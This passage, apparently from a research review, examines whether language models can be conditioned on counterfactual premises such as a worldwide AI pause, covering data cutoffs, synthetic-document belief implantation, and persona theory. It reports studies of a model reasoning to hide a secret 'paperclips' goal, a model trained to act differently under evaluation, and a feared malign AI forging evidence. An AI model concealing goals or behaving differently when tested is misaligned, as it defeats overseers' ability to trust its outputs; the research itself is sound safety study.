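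A model may give text about an event a low probability and still contain some information about the event, so Luo and colleagues also asked direct questions about 1,744 of the events. A correct answer had to give the year and some information that wasn't in the question. For each model, the table shows how many events from before its cutoff the best chat version tested recalled, and how the underlying model scored on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice school science questions on which guessing would score about 25%.

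| Model | End of training text | Parameters | Earlier events recalled | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 0% | 30.3% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.34 billion | 0.2% | 33.9% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 5.6% | 36.7% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 6.2% | 43.3% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 34.5% | 55.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 billion | not tested | 50.8% |
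| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | not tested | 77.4% |

No historical model correctly answered more than 0.1% of the questions about events after its cutoff. These low scores don't prove that the cutoffs work, because the models also failed to recall most events from before their cutoffs. TypewriterLM recalled only 6.2% of those earlier events. If it recalled leaked events at the same rate, a score of 0.1% would mean that about 1.6% of later events had entered its training data. The true figure could be higher, because leaked events probably appear in fewer documents and are harder to recall.

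Levine and colleagues found clearer leaks when they questioned their own model, Talkie. It could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list some of his legislation. It could also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, although the researchers had used a classifier to remove text that didn't belong to the period.

Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to a cataloguing problem. Catalogues can date a journal by the year it began, so later volumes of journals founded before 1913 had passed the filter. Some old books also contain modern introductions, footnotes or library stamps. A developer who wants text from before a machine learning ban would face the same problem with web pages whose contents are newer than their recorded dates.

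A third project, Ranke-4B, has models trained on 80 billion tokens, with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. The forum thread *History LLMs* quotes Ranke-4B's developers as saying that the 1913 model "doesn't know about WWI because WWI hasn't happened in its textual universe". An operator would want this kind of ignorance, but *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), like the forecasting studies described earlier, reports that a prompt doesn't reliably produce it.

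### The price of old data

Talkie scored slightly higher than GPT-2 XL on the science questions, but it has more than eight times as many parameters. Levine and colleagues made a more careful comparison by training a "modern twin" on web text, with the same design and amount of computation as Talkie. Talkie did worse than the twin on average. Removing questions that a person in 1930 couldn't have been expected to answer roughly halved the gap, and the two models were similar in basic language and number skills.

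Poor scanning may explain some of the rest. A model trained on old texts scanned by ordinary software reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computation. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. An operator who wanted a cutoff in 2000 could use much more text that was digital from the start, so scanning errors should do less harm. Luo and colleagues mention several families of models built for financial research, with a separate model for each year from 2000 to 2024, but the largest has only 4 billion parameters.

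Turning a model trained on old text into a chatbot can introduce modern influences. Talkie's developers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers, and after this training an earlier version wrote in the list format common on the modern web. Luo and colleagues avoided some of this by training TypewriterLM on answers that used only words from a historical source, plus common function words such as "the". Skipping chat training would avoid the problem entirely but make the model's knowledge harder to elicit. Talkie recalled 2.9% of the earlier events before chat training and 34.5% afterwards.

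The operator also needs a predictor that can produce new ideas. Levine and colleagues want to test whether historical models can arrive at discoveries made after their cutoffs, such as the helicopter Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. They mention that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

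So far, they have reported a much easier test. They gave models trained on text from before 1931 a few examples of Python programs, then asked them to write new ones, allowing 100 attempts at each problem. The models improved slowly with size but did far worse than models trained on web text. Every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to an example. In one case, talkie was given a function that encoded a message by shifting its letters, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus.

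This falls short of alignment research. A predictor whose training data stops in 2000 would know much more about computers than talkie does, but it would have read almost nothing about alignment and nothing about large language models. The operator could put recent papers in the prompt, but those papers describe the systems that the early cutoff was meant to exclude.

### Deleting one subject

Deleting one subject while keeping the rest of the data up to date gives up less. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance* with biology that might help someone build a weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a blocklist. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage.

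O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering left their models with little knowledge of the deleted subject, and they saw no loss in unrelated abilities. Even their two-stage filter, which used a small classifier to check flagged documents, took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

The filtered models also substantially resisted learning the deleted subject during up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens about it. This was more than ten times better than existing methods that try to suppress knowledge after a model has learned it. But 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the original training data, so the result doesn't show that the models would resist more extensive retraining.

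The models could still use the deleted information when it appeared in the prompt. This was a weakness for O'Brien and colleagues, who wanted to keep dangerous knowledge away from users, but it would help an operator. A predictor that has never read about modern AI could still work on an alignment problem described in its prompt. But it could also infer from a carelessly written prompt that modern AI exists.

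Recent AI would be harder to remove than dangerous biology because it appears in so many other subjects. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing this in *Alignment Pretraining*. To find out whether training on text about badly behaved AI makes a language model behave badly, they trained models the same size as those of O'Brien and colleagues, with and without most discussion of AI. Their blocklist flagged 9.30% of the main training data and 7.88% of the data in the final stage. They replaced the missing text by repeating documents they had kept.

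They then gave each model descriptions of situations in which an AI assistant had to choose between an aligned action and a misaligned one. The model trained on unfiltered text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the one trained on filtered text did so 31% of the time. On a second set of questions, drawn from textbooks, the figures were 40% and 22%.

These choices can be read as predictions of what an AI assistant would do, which is close to what the operator cares about. A predictor that predicts bad behavior from AI systems less often may also be less likely to predict a malign author. But a model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action 50% of the time, so the unfiltered model's 45% is weak evidence of a clear prediction either way. The filtered model also retained basic information about AI, so Tice and colleagues changed its predictions about how AI systems behave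 without making it predict a world without them.

Neither experiment tested whether the models had learned the filter. Researchers could test this by asking a filtered model to explain facts that only make sense if the missing subject exists. If a model trained without recent AI predicted that the boom in data centers had some ordinary cause, such as video streaming, that would suggest it was predicting a different world. If it left an odd gap in the explanation, it might be predicting our world with AI edited out.

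### Removing what AI systems wrote

A developer could keep discussion of AI in the data and remove only text that AI systems wrote. Hubinger and colleagues hope that a model trained this way would learn that AI exists but that the text it predicts is never written by one. If it kept to that rule, it would always predict a human author, and the operator wouldn't need a premise about a halt or a ban.

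They think that if any AI-written text gets through the filter, the rule will no longer fit the data and the model is unlikely to learn it. If a collection contains 10 million AI-written documents and the filter misses one in 10,000, the model will still read about 1,000 of them. Perfect filtering is difficult even for the historical models, whose developers only have to get a date right, and an AI-written page may carry no sign of its origin.

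Even with perfect filtering, the model might learn a different rule, such as that its data contains nothing by the AI systems of a certain period. That rule would allow for text by later systems. Researchers don't know enough about how models generalize from the way their data was collected to rule this out.

A third problem, which Hubinger and colleagues consider perhaps the most serious, is that a malign AI could persuade or trick people into writing what it wants. No filter for AI authorship would catch this text, because people wrote it. If a predictor assigns this scenario some probability, even an excellent alignment paper with a human author raises its estimate that a malign AI is behind the paper. Data that ends before anyone could have built such an AI avoids the problem, at least for the period the data covers.

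### Documents about events that never happened

Developers can add text about the counterfactual world to the training data instead of deleting text about the real one. In a technique called synthetic document finetuning, a language model writes thousands of documents that treat a false claim as true, and developers train another model on them. For an AI pause, the documents could be news reports, company announcements, textbook chapters and interviews.

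*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes 25 models, each trained on 10,000 documents about one false fact, including news articles, textbook passages, scripts and commentary. Researchers then argued with the models over several turns. The trained-in facts held up better than facts stated in another model's prompt, even though that model had been specially trained to accept prompted facts. This is a reason to prefer training over prompting if an operator expects the predictor to meet a lot of contradictory evidence while it writes.

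The method works even when the documents are unconvincing. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that a Llama model rated the documents on most topics as highly synthetic, often nearly as synthetic as documents that began with a warning that they were synthetic. Training on them still changed its beliefs. Rewriting the documents several times barely made them look more real to the original model, and made them look less real to Claude 4 Sonnet.

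A false fact's plausibility still matters. *Believe It or Not* tests facts that range from fairly plausible to egregious. In one set of experiments, the two changes to the method that most weakened belief stopped the model from accepting the egregious facts at all. An operator who tries to implant a very implausible claim therefore needs to get the method right.

How hard it would be to implant an AI pause would depend on the kind of pause. A three-month halt at a few companies, starting just after the real data ends, contradicts nothing in that data and resembles past events. A worldwide halt since 2020 conflicts with millions of documents the model has already read, and is probably much closer to an egregious fact. Ten thousand documents might teach the model to say that the halt happened without changing its expectations about chip sales, office software or who writes research papers.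 Those expectations matter more to the operator than what the model says about the halt.

Success on one question also doesn't guarantee success on another. O'Brien and colleagues tried synthetic document training at scale for their own purpose and reported negative results.

A predictor that treats the added documents as evidence should reason about them as it would about a prompt. If the halt had a probability of 0.05% before training, the malign share would therefore still be about 50%. Deleting contradictions can lower this share because it makes the halt less surprising, whereas adding reports only gives the predictor more to explain. Real training may not work this way, since the Llama model changed its beliefs after training on documents it considered fake.

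Another drawback of the documents is that AI systems write them. A model that recognizes their style learns that its training data includes AI-written text, and may then predict that an AI wrote the research too. People could write the documents instead, but writing 10,000 of them would take a long time.

The second is that invented documents need invented dates and sources. Hubinger and colleagues recommend that developers commit to using only genuine dates and web addresses in training, and make this as obvious to the model as possible. An operator could still put a false date in a prompt, because the model would have no evidence that its training data contained false dates, but training it on fake newspaper articles would provide that evidence.

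### Changing what the model expects of AI authors

Added documents could also reduce the risk when the predictor attributes an answer to an AI. Hubinger and colleagues suggest, mainly as a backup, that the operator's premise include evidence that developers build any powerful AI by a relatively safe method. If the predictor still attributes the answer to an AI, it is then more likely to predict a well-behaved one. The researchers doubt this could be the main approach, because the operator would have to know of a method that the predictor also predicts would work.

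Tice and colleagues tested something similar through training. They added 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents, about 1% of the training data, in which AI systems chose the aligned action in difficult situations. The share of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9%. On the textbook questions, for which they had written no matching documents, it fell from 40% to 6%. Average performance across seven ability tests dropped by at most 4 percentage points.

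The effect persisted after chat training. When the models had a system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on the added documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Adding documents only in the last tenth of the original training gave most of the benefit, so a developer wouldn't have to train a new model from the beginning.

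Documents about misaligned AI had a less predictable effect. They raised the share of misaligned choices from 45% to 51% on the first set of questions but made no difference on the textbook questions. After chat training, the model trained on them chose the misaligned action less often than the ordinary model. A developer therefore can't assume that training a model on documents about a behavior will make it predict that behavior more often.

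Predicting that an assistant will choose the better of two described actions is also easier than predicting a trustworthy research paper. A model may have learned that AI assistants in stories refuse to deceive people, yet still predict that a complete alignment solution published today most likely came from a hidden malign AI.

### Fine-tuning on another era

Training a finished modern model on a fairly small number of old texts is much cheaper than training a historical model from scratch. Willison's *MonadGPT* describes a chatbot made this way, by training a version of the Mistral model on 11,000 early modern texts in English, French and Latin. The chatbot answers in historical language and uses dated references. A developer could also train a modern model on writing from before 2000, or on invented documents from a world without AI, and hope that it starts to answer as if that time or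 world were the present.

Fine-tuning a modern model on period text seems to change its style more than its knowledge. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a classical Chinese model with its own knowledge cutoff, does not count MonadGPT as having such a cutoff, because it started from a modern model. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) reports that human readers could still tell a fine-tuned model's writing from authentic period text. Models that were only given instructions did worse. Some that were told to write as people of 1914 included disclaimers about not knowing something "as of 1914" in up to 20% of their texts.

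The same researchers trained a small model, GPT-1914, entirely on books published between 1880 and 1914. They estimate that this might have cost $1,440 at commercial prices, and they consider it the only one of their methods guaranteed to avoid anachronism. The leaks in talkie and TypewriterLM suggest that this guarantee depends on the books being dated correctly. GPT-1914 is also far too small to write useful research.

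Leftover modern knowledge can help an operator, because a predicted researcher from a world without AI could write a more useful alignment paper if they somehow knew how neural networks behave. But that leftover knowledge would also include the fact that AI systems write research papers, and a change of style is little evidence against an AI author.

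## How current language models treat premises they find implausible

In all the earlier cases, the operator needs a predictor that accepts a strange premise and works out what would follow. Hubinger and colleagues did not know how far language models do this, and they ended their 2023 paper with a list of experiments that could help find out.

One experiment tests how a model's predictions change as a premise becomes less likely. The researcher tells the model that "GPU production has gone down significantly", that "all AIs spontaneously melted", or that "it is currently ancient Greece". The first premise is plausible because chip production sometimes falls. The second is less plausible because AI systems are files, and no known process could melt them all at once. The third conflicts with almost everything the model has read, and even with the modern English it is written in.

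The results are also harder to interpret because the right answer changes between these premises. Suppose the researcher asks for a new alignment paper each time. After a fall in chip production, the paper might use smaller models. In ancient Greece, nobody would write such a paper, so an accurate predictor might produce a dialogue about virtue instead. That answer would be useless to the researcher, but it could mean that the model followed the premise correctly.

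Another of their proposals avoids this problem by using a subject where people can check the answer. The researcher gives the model an excerpt from an electromagnetism textbook but changes the number of spatial dimensions from three to seven. The model might continue with science fiction, repeat the real textbook as if nothing had changed, give the correct physics for seven dimensions, or do something else.

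The correct physics isn't hard to work out. The electric field of a point charge spreads over the surface of a sphere, which in *n* dimensions grows with the distance *r* as *r*^(*n* − 1), so the field weakens as 1/*r*² in three dimensions and as 1/*r*⁶ in seven. Doubling the distance divides the field by 4 in our world and by 64 in the textbook's. Describing the magnetic field at each point takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 numbers, which is 3 in our world and 21 in seven dimensions. A model that writes 1/*r*² for the electric field has reverted to three-dimensional physics, even if it keeps mentioning seven dimensions.

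Both experiments vary how far the premise departs from what the model has seen. But a model may not assign a low probability to a premise that people find far-fetched. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) reports that language models' probabilities do not reliably separate impossible events from improbable ones. One of its experiments used pairs in which one critical word made an event possible and another made it impossible. The models did worse when the impossible word was more closely related in meaning to its context, more typical or more common. A model might therefore assign too high a probability to a premise in familiar words. This matters because the malign AI's share depends on the predictor's own probabilities.

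A model can give a bad answer to a question with an implausible premise because it ignores the premise, treats it as fiction, recognizes it as a prompt or a test, or attributes it to a malign AI.

### Ignoring the premise

The clearest evidence is about models ignoring what they read. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested what six models do when a document contradicts what they already know. Its 1,294 questions covered drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. Each model answered first from memory, then again with a document that contained either the correct answer or an altered one.

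The table shows how often the models followed the document. In the first two columns of figures, the model's own answer was correct and the document was false. In the last column, the model's own answer was wrong and the document was correct.

| Model | Adopted the false answer | Kept its own correct answer | Adopted the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 88.1% |
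| Gemini 1.5 | 49.0% | 38.8% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3 | 52.9% | 20.8% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 84.1% |

Wu and colleagues wanted models to reject false documents, because companies use documents to keep chatbots accurate. An operator with a counterfactual premise instead wants the model to accept it. GPT-3.5 accepted false documents most often and Claude Opus least often, though Claude Opus was the most accurate model overall. These models are all much older than today's strongest ones, but if the pattern continues, better assistants will be harder to convince of a false present.

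Wu and colleagues multiplied numerical answers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved dates by up to a century, and replaced names with slightly different, invented or comical ones. The further an answer was from the truth, the less often the models adopted it. For example, the maximum daily dose of one drug was 30 mg, and GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. It accepted a document that gave 45 mg, but went back to 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg.

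One apparent exception among the examples is weak evidence against the trend, because the "true" answer was itself impossible. GPT-4o accepted an Olympic speed skating record ten times as long as the listed one, but the listed record for 10,000 metres was 49.45 seconds, which would require a speed of more than 700 km/h.

The comical names are more revealing, because GPT-4o sometimes answered with the real name instead. Asked who had partnered a certain tennis player in 2007, it wrongly answered Tatiana Poutchek from memory. When given a document that named "Sandy Bubbleyumya", it answered Sandy Gumulya, the real partner. Similarly, when a document gave a man's birthplace as "Simpsonsopolis", it changed its answer from Kharkiv to Simferopol, which is correct. Unless the real names also appeared elsewhere in the documents, the model seems to have treated the strange names as errors and corrected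 them. Hubinger and colleagues list this among the things a model might do with an altered text. If a model did the same with a report of a worldwide AI halt, the operator would get research from a world where AI development had continued.

Models also rejected documents more often when they had assigned a higher probability to their own answer. This is a problem for premises about AI, because a recent model was trained on an enormous amount of text about chatbots and so assigns a high probability to their existence. A premise about an obscure treaty negotiation would probably be rejected less often.

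Adding four documents made GPT-4o and Claude Opus less likely to adopt the false answer. Wu and colleagues chose these documents for their similarity to the question and did not write them to support the false answer, so the result doesn't refute the earlier advice to support a premise with more observations. It does suggest that an operator should be careful about mixing real background material with invented reports.

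### Following the words without following the premise

A model can also accept a false statement without working out what it implies. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) describes tests of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Each prompt had an introductory word, a false statement and the beginning of the same statement again for the model to finish. When the introductory word was "Redefine", the model gave the false ending 5,794 times and the true one 304 times, so about 5% of these answers were true.

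The simplest explanation for these results is that GPT-2 small was mostly copying the last relevant word, even though it seemed to be following the premise very well. The introductory word hardly mattered. True endings made up about 6.4% of the answers after "Assess" and only 3.4% after "Fact Check", whereas a model that understood the instruction to check facts should have given more true answers after "Fact Check".

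The false statement outweighed the fact stored in the model but did not replace it. When the researchers altered two of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, the share of true endings after "Redefine" rose to about 46%. The model could therefore return to the stored fact in a longer answer.

Larger models copy less crudely, but the knowledge-cutoff tests described earlier showed a similar gap between direct questions about facts and questions about the consequences of a later event. This gap matters for an alignment paper from a changed world, which consists almost entirely of the consequences of that change.

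Researchers need a task with a known right answer to measure this kind of reasoning properly. *Counterfactual reasoning* (2025) describes a numerical one. The model sees a series of input-output pairs, then a marker that identifies one pair, then a new input for that pair. It has to predict what the pair's output would have been with the new input. The error is the squared difference between the prediction and the right answer.

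For example, suppose each output is twice the input plus a hidden amount that differs from pair to pair. If one pair has an input of 3 and an output of 7, its hidden amount is 1. With an input of 5, the output would have been 11. The model has to infer the hidden amount from the original pair, change the input, and calculate the new output. This method comes from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation. Because the numbers are new to the model, they don't conflict with facts it has stored, so success on this test wouldn't show that a model can set aside what it has learned about AI.

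Under an observation conditional, a predictor that sees reports of a halt infers their probable cause, which could be a malign AI. Pearl's method instead treats the halt as a change imposed from outside and leaves the background as it was. The halt is therefore no evidence about its cause, and the probability of a malign AI stays at the baseline however strange the halt is.

A prompt that begins "Suppose AI training had stopped" might lead a language model to reason in Pearl's way. That would be much safer than the formula for observation conditionals implies, but an operator couldn't tell from the answer whether the model had reasoned that way. Hubinger and colleagues ask whether researchers could impose a condition by fixing a model's internal states instead of its input. Researchers can already do this for some personality traits, such as sycophancy and secrecy. A worldwide halt in AI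 training is much more complicated to represent, and researchers would first have to find where the model represents it.

### Reading it as fiction

The evidence on fiction is weaker. The informal checks from 2023, in which text-davinci-002 judged newspaper articles with future dates, gave inconsistent results. Hubinger and colleagues also describe a hypothetical video that subtly violates the laws of physics. A model might treat the video as part of an animated film, then predict the next scene.

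In a more recent example, from *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants and wrote the beginning of its private reasoning. In that text, the model reminded itself not to reveal its secret goal, and the text stopped just before naming the goal. The model continued with "making paperclips", reasoned about how to keep this hidden, and then gave an ordinary, harmless answer.

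An AI that wants to make paperclips is a standard example in writing about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's training encouraged this goal. They think the model chose a plausible secret for an AI character based on the AI characters in its training data. The premise was false and came with no explanation, so the model drew an explanation from familiar stories.

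This is one example about a character, not a test of how models treat news from a counterfactual world. But nuclear war is not the only premise in the earlier cases that resembles popular fiction, and some of that fiction has a plot that depends on a hidden AI. An operator who uses such a premise could get a story that fits the genre instead of useful research.

### Recognizing a prompt or a test

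When an operator writes a false news report and gives it to a model, the correct explanation for the text is that somebody wrote it as a prompt. Hubinger and colleagues expect a predictor to favor this explanation once the premise becomes unlikely enough, especially since its training data probably contains many prompts and their answers.

This changes the earlier calculation, which left such explanations out. Suppose that a real halt and a malign AI each have the usual invented probability of 0.05%, so that each has a share of about 50%. Now add a 1% chance that the reports are only a prompt. The three explanations then have a total probability of about 1.1%, and the prompt accounts for about 91% of that. The malign AI's share falls to about 4.5%, but so does the share of the real halt, which is the world the operator wanted to ask about.

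How the predictor responds depends on how it learned to handle prompts. It might continue the prompt, in which case the operator gets more invented news instead of a research paper. Or it might recognize the prompt and still predict what would follow if the reports were genuine. Hubinger and colleagues hope for the second behavior and consider it quite plausible. It would make the answers useful again but also bring back the original risk. Once the predictor sets aside the possibility of a prompt, the only explanations left are the real halt and the malign AI, at about 50% each.

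Models sometimes continue a prompt as if it were stored text. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the formatting that normally marks a user's message. Instead of writing a poem, the model closed a quotation mark and continued with the technical details of a Jupyter notebook, a type of file that programmers use to store code and notes. It was apparently treating the request as an entry in such a file. Hubinger and colleagues raised a similar concern in 2023, suggesting that a faithful predictor might treat its prompt as part of a database of prompts. The request for a poem was ordinary, so this can happen even when a premise isn't strange.

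A model may behave differently when it recognizes that a prompt is a test. Marks and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Hua and co-authors trained Llama Nemotron on documents claiming that the model added type hints (optional labels in Python code) only when it was being evaluated. After this training, the model added type hints when it was told about an evaluation or could infer one.

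The result shows that a model can pick up signs of a test from its context and act on them. It doesn't show how often other models recognize a test or how much they change their behavior when they do, because the researchers had deliberately taught this model to treat tests differently. Anthropic's checks before releasing a model include monitoring its internal activity for awareness of being evaluated.

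When a model mistakes an implausible premise for a test, the likely harm to the operator is an answer written to suit that test. A model asked what researchers wrote after a nuclear war might think the question is testing its attitude to violence and write a careful essay about peace. It might also write an excellent alignment paper because it expected a grader, and the premise would then seem to have worked even though it had no effect.

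### Hiding the prompt from the model

Hubinger and colleagues suggest making prompts harder to recognize by screening them with a second model, called a discriminator. The discriminator judges whether each document looks like a real observation or a prompt, and the operator uses only the documents it accepts as real. It has to be at least as good as the predictor at noticing fakes, because otherwise the predictor could notice signs of a fake that the discriminator missed.

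Choosing a suitable discriminator may be hard. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) concerns assistants with a secret instruction, for example to love owls and spread that love through every answer. As the title indicates, base models, which have only been through the first stage of training, predicting text, can notice signs missed by a model told to look for them. Invented news reports are a different kind of deception, but if the same holds for them, an operator who asks a chatbot whether reports look real could pass along fakes that a base model would recognize.

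Some documents are also much easier to check than to fake. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, and nobody has published its two prime factors. Anyone could check a document that claimed to contain them by multiplying the two numbers, but a forger would have to find them first. Hubinger and colleagues suggest leaving out whatever the operator can't fake and letting the predictor fill the gap with its own estimate. They point out that the gap could look suspicious if exactly the things that are hard to fake are missing.

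The operator could also have another AI write the documents, which might remove small inconsistencies that a person would leave in. The predictor might then predict an AI author, as with synthetic training documents. A more unusual idea is to give the predictor the discriminator's verdict instead of a document, such as "the discriminator says this image contains a dog", and let it work out what the image looks like. For a halt, the verdict might be that a set of news reports described one. The operator then doesn't have to invent details that could be wrong.

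Making documents look more realistic helped little in the experiments with synthetic documents described earlier. Hubinger and colleagues were already skeptical of hiding prompts from a capable model, and thought it more promising for the model to know about the prompt and answer as if the prompt were genuine. They expected developers to work on this anyway, because customers have little use for a model that only extends its prompts.

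### Blaming a malign AI

The fourth possibility has the most serious consequences and the least evidence. The experiments above found no model that attributed a false premise to a malign AI and then wrote what that AI would write. The case for it rests on the calculation and on the assumption that a good predictor would reason roughly that way.

Hubinger and colleagues propose some easy tests of the first step. A researcher could tell a model that a very advanced technology exists, such as machines that build things molecule by molecule, and ask whether people or AI systems developed it. Or the researcher could show the model an expert's and an amateur's attempt at the same task and ask which came from an AI. If models name an AI more often on tasks where AI systems outperform people, they are making the inference from the chess example. That result would not show that they also infer that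 the AI is malign and has faked the evidence.

Critics doubt that a model trained on human text could usefully predict a malign superintelligence, since its training text includes nothing written by one. One critic of Hubinger's more recent work expects such a prediction to be incoherent and merely clever-sounding. The paperclip answer fits this view, because it is an amateurish idea of an evil AI and would not persuade anyone to adopt a research plan.

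Hubinger finds similar examples more worrying, because such over-the-top misaligned behavior suggests that nobody has yet pushed models very far towards predicting highly capable characters. As developers demand better work, models will have to predict characters capable of producing it, and the misaligned ones among them will be more dangerous. On this view, we should expect no clear example today, because models are still too weak to produce a convincing one.

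### Are fine-tuned models still predictors?

This evidence bears on the proposal only if the models tested are predictors. The systems people use today have gone through post-training, in which developers train a base model further to give helpful, accurate and harmless answers. An assistant that rejects a false document is working as intended, but a pure predictor that did so would be making a mistake if the document were part of what it had observed.

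Marks and colleagues describe the persona selection model, which offers one way to connect the two. A base model learns to predict many kinds of characters, including real people, fictional people and AI systems. Post-training then selects one of them, the Assistant, and refines it. When somebody talks to a chatbot, the underlying model is still predicting text, mostly what the Assistant would write. Marks and colleagues credit the idea to several earlier works, including the 2023 paper by Hubinger and colleagues.

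A stricter version treats post-training as another kind of conditional. Each training example is evidence about who is writing, and it makes explanations that predicted it more likely relative to those that predicted something else, much as in Bayes' rule. The finished model then predicts text using the updated probabilities.

One result fits this version well. After researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it also gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct only from 1876 to 1889. The natural explanation is that the old names made a nineteenth-century speaker more likely, and the model then answered other questions as that speaker would. If so, the model inferred a different present from an indirect clue, which is what the proposal needs.

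The cause a model infers also matters. Researchers found that training a model to write insecure code can make it express a desire to harm people in unrelated conversations. This effect disappeared when they used the same code but changed the user's request to ask for insecure code. The code suggested a malicious or careless author when nobody had asked for it to be insecure, and somebody following instructions when the user had. An operator would hope to control a predictor's explanation of a halt in the same way, by adding context that makes an innocent cause likely.

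But post-training also changes models in ways that pure prediction doesn't explain. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message about a coin flip. Heads meant the model would calculate the probability of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails meant it would help somebody poison a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the result, and the model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%.

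A predictor should give each side of the coin about 50%, and the base model typically did. The effect appeared across 50 versions of the test that used different tasks and swapped the sides. The model was writing the user's words at that point, not the Assistant's, so the Assistant's preferences seem to have affected its prediction of an event in the world.

If the model assigns lower probabilities to outcomes the Assistant dislikes, it would distort almost any premise about a catastrophe. An operator who asks about a nuclear war may get a milder war with more survivors, or a last-minute ceasefire. The model would also assign the premise itself a lower probability than a neutral predictor would, and the operator would have no simple way to correct for the difference.

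Post-training also creates some internal features that the base model lacks. They made up less than 1% of the features in one study, but Marks and colleagues mention that such features often relate to refusals and to responses to false information. A false premise may therefore trigger the part of an assistant that works least like a predictor, so results such as those in *ClashEval* may not hold for base models.

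*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) makes a similar point about imitating people. A base model adapts its personality to the text it is given. Post-training removes much of this flexibility because developers want an assistant to have a consistent voice and give similar answers to the same request. An operator who wants a model to write like a researcher in another world needs to restore that flexibility.

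Marks and colleagues imagine a model that has learned to predict both Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events only up to 2020. Developers then train it to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could do this by predicting an Alice who lies, or by switching to Bob, who really doesn't know. An operator asking about a world without recent AI wants the model to predict Bob. Forecasting experiments by Li and colleagues suggest that instructed chat models often produce something closer to Alice, since their forecasts still benefited from events they were supposed to ignore.

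### Doubts about personas

Other researchers question how much of a model's behavior a chosen character can explain. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes assistants that pick up traits from human characters in stories when the assistants resemble those characters. Many of the traits were arbitrary quirks, such as mentioning bees or crows after an unrelated trigger, and the training data is unlikely to have contained a coherent character with that habit. So although the result looks like persona selection, the models seem to have learned some new behavior directly, without first inferring what sort of person would show it.

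*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts that persona theory predicts how easily developers can make models helpful and harmless, but calls it an incomplete account of current and future AI behavior. The essay says it is risky to rely on choosing a good character for an artificial superintelligence (ASI).

Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and developers reward what works, is the main source of doubt about agents. *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* points out that developers are now expanding this training to make models more powerful, especially at reasoning, and that much of the serious risk may come from it. A system trained this way can learn to pursue goals without imitating anyone. For example, programs have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go from a random starting point, with no human games to copy.

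Researchers don't yet know how much language models learn from scratch in post-training. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their original data, which suggests that post-training mostly brings out existing abilities. In another study they cite, small models seemed to gain a new ability to solve difficult chess puzzles. They expect that much more post-training would make models less like the predictors they started from. However, developers expanded post-training substantially during 2025, and Marks and colleagues did not find that persona selection became a worse guide to behavior that year.

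Hubinger and colleagues suggest ways to test this on a particular model. One is to look for a prompt that makes the base model do something the fine-tuned model can do. If such a prompt always exists, fine-tuning has acted like a conditional. Another is to compare the model's behavior with people's. For example, a researcher could tell the model that people will do whatever it predicts, ask which experiment they will run next, and see whether it favors simple experiments with easily predicted results. The researcher would then ask again, but tell the model that people will ignore its answer. A model that pursues goals much more consistently than people do is probably not just predicting a person.

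An operator could avoid much of this uncertainty by using a base model. The coin flip results suggest that its predictions are more neutral, and it adapts more readily to unusual text. But base models are awkward to use. When Hubinger and colleagues tried some of their prompts on the original davinci model with its most predictable settings, it often repeated itself or recited memorized passages. Developers also don't usually offer base versions of their strongest models to the public, so an outside researcher may have to choose between a capable assistant and a weaker base model.

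### What Hubinger and Hudson have said since

About a year after the 2023 paper appeared, Rubi Hudson wrote that reactions had been mostly positive, but that few people had taken up its ideas and its authors had mostly moved on to other work. Hudson thought the arguments for studying predictive models were as strong as ever, and was working on predictions that influence their own outcomes.

Hudson also conceded that a model able to predict the real world can't necessarily predict hypothetical ones, and that predicting alternative pasts or unlikely events might require additional training. Hudson sees this as a difficulty for asking about hypothetical worlds, not for predictive models in general. For example, people could still use a predictor to forecast the results of a policy they were actually considering.

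Hubinger has said that he still thinks about the paper a lot and considers it very relevant. If future AI systems look much like present ones, he expects some of the major problems to be those the paper describes, particularly that a predictor might predict the output of a deceptive AI. In his comment, he defends the paper's account of the danger more than its plan for producing research.

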